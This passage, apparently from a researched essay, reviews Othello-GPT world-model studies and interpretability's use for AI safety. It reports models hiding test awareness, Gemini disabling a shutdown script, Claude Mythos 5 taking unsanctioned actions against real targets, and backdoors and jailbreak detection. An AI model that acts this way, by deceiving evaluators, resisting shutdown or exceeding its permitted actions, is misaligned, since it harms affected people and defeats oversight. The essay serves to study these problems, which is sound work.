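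The later paper tested a close variant of this method on 1,000 positions, adding a multiple of the direction at every layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as Li's much more complex procedure. Erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

If later layers didn't use the board representation, these edits would have changed the probe's output but not the model's predicted moves. A successful edit is also unlikely to happen by chance, because the altered board determines exactly which moves should become legal or illegal.

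*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) describes a feature that a probe could detect accurately but that edits could only partly control. Baldwin trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner, choosing the legal square nearest to it 80% of the time. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But when Baldwin edited the activations along the probe's direction, the network's preference shifted only partly, and larger edits made its predictions incoherent. Much of the probe's success probably came from the discs themselves, which pile up in the favoured corner. A similar probe scored 93% on the original network, which had never trained on games with favoured corners.

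Edits to the board worked much better, though not perfectly. Baldwin could flip single discs by editing a single layer. He could also replace the whole residual stream halfway through the network with one built from a different game's position, and the network then mostly predicted legal moves for the new position. But flipping A1 in one game also flipped B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them in the games.

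The network can also find legal moves without relying on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. With few empty squares left, some shortcut may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

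### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, students in a training programme under Nanda examined how the network computes the state of the board. Their answer, which Mitchell discusses at length, was a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron, for instance, responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are both occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved.

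The rule is often right, because a move on A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it. But it doesn't account for who owned those discs. If B4 already belonged to the mover and C4 to the opponent, the move traps nothing in that direction and the rule gives the wrong owner for C4. Other rules then have to outweigh it. A rule about A4 to D4 also doesn't cover the same pattern one row down. This recalls the systematicity argument, because a person who understood trapping would not need to learn it again for each row.

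Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles that moved along other circles. She accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task. But she thinks nobody has shown that it is abstract or efficient to use, and she doubts that it would adapt to a 10×10 board.

This objection to the world-model claim confuses how the network computes the board with whether it represents the board. A messy calculation can still produce an accurate representation, and the edits show that later layers use it. There is also reason to expect a messy calculation, because a transformer cannot feed its finished board back in as the starting point for the next move, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as a game has moves, and Othello-GPT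 has eight layers for up to 60 moves. Many partial rules running in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

Researchers also can't run the 10×10 test directly, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. They would have to retrain it and see whether its knowledge of the smaller board helped. Mitchell's underlying question, whether that knowledge carries over to anything new, is still fair.

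### Coherence and transfer

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the position, but over 99% of its moves will be legal because columns are rarely full.

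They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If two openings lead to different boards and a continuation is legal on only one of them, the network should allow it only after the opening that leads to that board. They also tried "detours", replacing some of the network's moves with other legal moves to see whether it could still finish the game legally. They ran all of these tests on both of Li's networks.

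| Network | Same board treated alike | Different boards told apart (precision / recall) | Legal games when 10% of moves are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 97% |

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work as showing that generative models fail to learn the true world model. For Othello, that is true of the championship network, which fails badly, but not of the random-game network Nanda studied, which passes almost perfectly.

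The contrast makes Nanda's result harder to generalise. Random games cover a wide range of possible positions, while expert games cover a small and unusual part of that range, and human writing is surely more like the expert games. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi directions in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being a random detour, and 8% when the chance was 10%. A network trained on random walks coped with both detour rates. Yet even that network treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time, although a linear probe could read its location with 99% accuracy, so a good probe result doesn't show that a network's map is coherent.

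In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network relies on the board position when it learns a new task. They trained networks on Othello games, then fine-tuned them on small invented tasks in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position. Their transformer scored 0.703 on this, where 1 is perfect. An identical transformer with no Othello training before the invented tasks scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer did worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

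They suspect that such networks track "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, and not much more. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right set of legal moves. This is closer to Nanda's result than it looks, because a probe that is 99.6% accurate on each square will still make a mistake on about a quarter of all boards if its errors are independent.

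The transfer test also has a weakness. A network's activations contain the order of the moves as well as the position, and fine-tuning on a few examples may use either. The result is good evidence that these networks don't use the board first when fine-tuned on a new task, but weaker evidence that they don't represent it. It also doesn't affect the evidence from the edits, which concern the task the network was trained for.

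### From Othello to language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned to make legal moves. Their internal board features were very similar, and the researchers could match these features between models with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. Li's finding therefore holds across several model designs, but all of these models learned from data consisting only of Othello games. The study does not show that a model would form a representation of the board from ordinary text.

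Nanda made the same distinction in 2023, in a passage headed "This is not about world models". He considered Li's experiment strong proof that next-token prediction can produce a world model, and thought his own work slightly strengthened it. He did not think this revealed much about whether real language models have world models. Othello-GPT has only one task, and the board is exactly what it needs for that task. He roughly estimated that the board takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream, two for each square. A language model has many other uses for that space, and he guessed that it would build a world model only where doing so improved prediction enough to justify the space.

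A model can often use a simpler method than building a world model. In chess, pieces don't change colour, so a model can find a knight's current square by looking up where that knight last moved. Nanda was agnostic about whether Bing Chat, which people had seen playing legal chess moves, had any representation of a chessboard. Others have been less careful about generalising from Othello to language. In a passage about language models in general, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still cites Othello-GPT as its evidence that world representations emerge in language models trained on game sequences.

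Vafa and colleagues tested language models directly in 2024, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the number means little now. Nanda had also anticipated this kind of failure, because he expected a world model in a language model to be one circuit among many, and the right prompt could easily activate a different one. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim that a language model has a world model very hard to refute from behaviour alone, so anyone who relies on that claim needs evidence from inside the model.

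### What a world model has to do

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a distribution over starting states. Every language model meets this definition, because the text so far can count as the state and adding a token as the action. A network with random weights also meets it, because it too can add a move to a list. The definition is therefore too loose to distinguish what Othello-GPT learned from what it had before training.

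Li and colleagues used "world model" in a more substantial sense, to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. If a world model must include a representation of the board that the network uses to choose its moves, the random-game network has one, and the edits are the evidence for it. If the network must also respond alike to all move sequences that reach the same position, the random-game network nearly qualifies, but the championship network does not.

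Mitchell sets an even stricter standard, that a world model should be compressed, easy to get answers from, and useful in situations the system has not met. The local rules are evidence against compression, and the 2025 transfer tests are evidence against usefulness in new situations, although those tests used different networks from Li's.

Li's definition is enough for someone who only wants to predict how an edit will change Othello-GPT's next move, but someone who wants to fine-tune such a network to report which player has more discs needs something closer to Mitchell's. In the 2025 study, networks that relied more on the board did better at that task.

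## Tests of usefulness for AI safety

In 2023, Nanda argued that interpretability can help people prevent harm, starting from the limits of testing. Developers want to know how a system will behave once people rely on it, but they can only observe its behaviour beforehand. A deceptive system that recognises a test can give the same answers as an honest one. The two systems must still differ internally, or they would not behave differently later. If researchers could find and understand that difference, they could tell which system was safe to deploy.

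Testing also has trouble with rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in one case out of a million, 100,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing it:

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.905$$

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan that the Alignment Research Center has not yet carried out. Its researchers hope to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure a model has learned, without having to observe such a failure.

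Most sceptics would agree that a model's behaviour can be misleading. They doubt that researchers can find the relevant difference inside a large model, or that looking for it works better than methods that need fewer resources.

### How much an explanation has to cover

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate between Nanda and other safety researchers, his critics called the field a reasonable bet but objected that its explanations accounted for too little of what models do. To measure this, researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it, such as a short program, and see how much worse the model's predictions become:

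$$\text{share explained}=\frac{L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{average}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss with the real part in place, and $L_{\text{average}}$ is the loss when that part always gives its average output. If these are 2 and 7, an explanation with a loss of 3 accounts for 80%.

The critics guessed that strict continuation of repeated patterns would account for 10–20% of what induction heads do. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to copy earlier words. Researchers he supervised had explained 77% of the head's effect, while a more specific explanation accounted for 30–40%.

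An explanation that covers 90% of a language model's performance might still be too incomplete to help with safety. Most of that performance comes from things a weak model can also do, such as basic grammar, and GPT-2 Small closes most of the gap between a crude baseline and GPT-4. One critic wanted explanations to cover about 99%, because by his or her rough estimate, one that covered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could then contain everything that made GPT-4 more capable, including whatever might make it dangerous.

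Nanda found this point compelling and agreed that the field was not yet useful for anything outside itself. But he thought GPT-4's advantage probably came from a few crucial places, so an explanation might cover those without scoring well overall. He also suspected that replacing one part disturbs the rest of the network, so the measurement itself would cause some of the lost performance. He accepted that anyone hoping to rule out deception by listing every feature of a model would need something like 99.9%.

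How much of a model researchers need to explain depends on what they want to do with the explanation. To show that a model contains no deception, they have to explain nearly all of it, because the deception could be in the part they haven't explained. To investigate a behaviour they already suspect, they need to explain only the parts responsible for it, and a measure averaged over ordinary text is weak evidence of whether they have found those parts. The critics also proposed the more practical test of doing something useful with interpretability and comparing the result with other methods.

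### Sparse autoencoders against probes

Nanda's team at DeepMind ran such a comparison in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to work well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

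The researchers trained classifiers on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character. To make the task harder, they also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, such as by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals.

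An ordinary linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. It scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

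Some simple algebra explains part of this. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a constant $b'$ plus a sum of dictionary directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, and leaves an error $e$. A probe with weights $w$ therefore computes

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot b'+\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot e$$

The probe can use every term, including the error $e$, while a classifier with 20 features can use only 20 terms of the sum. To see whether the error mattered, the researchers trained a second linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which contains the whole sum but not $e$. It scored less than 0.001 below the first probe on the original autoencoder's training prompts, but 0.048 below it on the new ones. So the autoencoder had discarded information that helped with unfamiliar prompts.

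The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of what it had to detect, whereas the autoencoder's dictionary was built before anyone chose the task. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be one, but the autoencoder failed to learn those concepts cleanly. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, and better training could fix only the second problem.

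The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the two original datasets. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The researchers removed this clue, which probably improved the linear probe's results too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws. Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, citing similar negative results from other groups.

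Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that people would be too impressed by the probe's score. The probe detected that the model recognised a harmful request, not that the model intended harm, and few people had yet had a chance to try to evade such probes. But they take little enough compute to run on every conversation, which makes them attractive as monitors. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported probes that detect when a model is cheating to obtain its reward.

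Good probes provide little evidence for the decomposition claim, since they find information without explaining it. They also need examples, which a developer won't have for a kind of deception nobody has thought of.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Sparse autoencoders should be better suited to finding something unexpected. In a study led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the winning team's member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

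This is one of the better results for the safety claim, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the teams also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful approaches were essentially elaborate searches of that text, and it is unclear whether they would work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident.

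A newer method seems to depend less on such clues. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to recover the vector from the description alone. When AI agents were tested on investigating a deliberately misaligned model, those given these descriptions outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without the model's training data. Training rewards the descriptions only for helping to recover the vector, so they may be false and need checking by other means.

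Individual neurons can serve as detectors without extra training or labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labels gave those classifiers an advantage, as in the DeepMind result. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

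To audit a fine-tuned model, Shone and Dunlap compared each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted, including backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test was easier than many real cases because the auditor had a copy of the model from before anything went wrong. There may be no such copy if a fault develops gradually during the main training.

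Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a good example of what the 2023 argument promised, because a model that gives wrong answers looks safe in a test, and researchers can only find out that it still has the right ones by examining its internals.

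### Nanda's change of view

Nanda gave Machine Learning Street Talk a second interview in December 2024, near the end of a year his team had spent largely on sparse autoencoders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he said his view had moved from a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success to "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

Nanda no longer expected anyone to understand a model so completely that they could rule out deception. He doubted that any other method could give such a guarantee either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He still wanted interpretability to help with testing models, monitoring them cheaply and working out what had happened when they misbehaved. He had already told AXRP in 2023 that partial knowledge might be enough, so the main change was that he had lost hope of getting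 much further than that.

In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also partly compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the results of causal interventions harder to interpret. The important behaviours now occurred in large models that reasoned at length and used tools, and most existing techniques worked poorly on them.

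The team instead recommended choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored 0% for misalignment on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them and chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers built a "steering vector" for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. In simplified form,

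$$v=x_{\text{test}}-x_{\text{ordinary}},\qquad x'=x-\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this very simple method.

The result supports the first part of the 2023 argument, that a model may behave well in a test but not elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how the model would really behave, because the vector might also cause bad behaviour directly. Nanda's team did not think this had happened but considered it important to check. The result also does not show that anyone understood the model, and the team classified the work as a use of model internals rather than interpretability.

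In another of its examples, the team did not look inside the model at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted in later tests by Palisade, a research group.)

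Some researchers resisted the new strategy. David Bau, asked for his opinion of it at a workshop, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working. He also reported that his team had trained new models with sparse connections and explained simple behaviours in them with about half a dozen parts. A comparable circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen whole attention heads.

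Gao's argument about future systems is good, but he admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise. One reader replied that even a perfect answer to a single question about a model would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This unexplained remainder is an old problem, and smaller circuits in specially trained models do not solve it for the models people use.

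### Monitoring and investigating incidents

Anthropic had pursued full decomposition longest and most prominently. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team would monitor models for misalignment they don't put into words and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

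One reason was that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens the case for trying the simplest methods first, at least when the simplest method is reading what a model writes. The Gemini investigation was easy because the model's written reasoning showed the source of its confusion.

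Another reason was a series of real incidents. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

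The institute's own researchers recreated the test and studied what the model did and wrote. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to why it acted. It may have believed that the targets were simulated, or it may have produced the claim as an excuse. These possibilities call for different remedies, and Lindsey wants evidence from inside the model for this kind of question.

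During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the model's output would have missed these cases. The researchers confirmed the findings with independent methods, which matters because a fluent description of an activation can still be wrong.

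Researchers still find incidents mostly by searching text. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

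### Concession or a different question

The sceptics of 2023 have largely won the argument about whether to aim for complete explanation. Nanda's team admits that, "in a strictly technical sense", it is giving up on the original goal. It also suspects that networks combine some readable structure with a long tail of messy rules that matter for performance, a view close to the argument from complexity. It reports little progress on the messy part. But neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has shown that full decomposition is impossible, and DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out success with more time and investment.

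The newer work tests whether interpretability is useful, rather than how much of a model's performance an explanation covers. The critics had asked for this change, and by their practical test the field has improved a great deal since 2023. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 revealed things that developers could not have learned by reading the models' answers. These cases are evidence against the claim that looking inside models is useless for safety.

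The Sonnet 4.5 audit is weaker evidence against the claim that networks cannot be understood. Someone can subtract a direction from a model's activations and see its behaviour change without knowing how the model computes that direction or what else depends on it. The audit also began with a specific suspicion, that the model knew it was being tested. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8% when Anthropic suppressed that awareness. If it had stayed at 0%, Anthropic could not have concluded that the model was safe, because the vector might not have removed all of the awareness.
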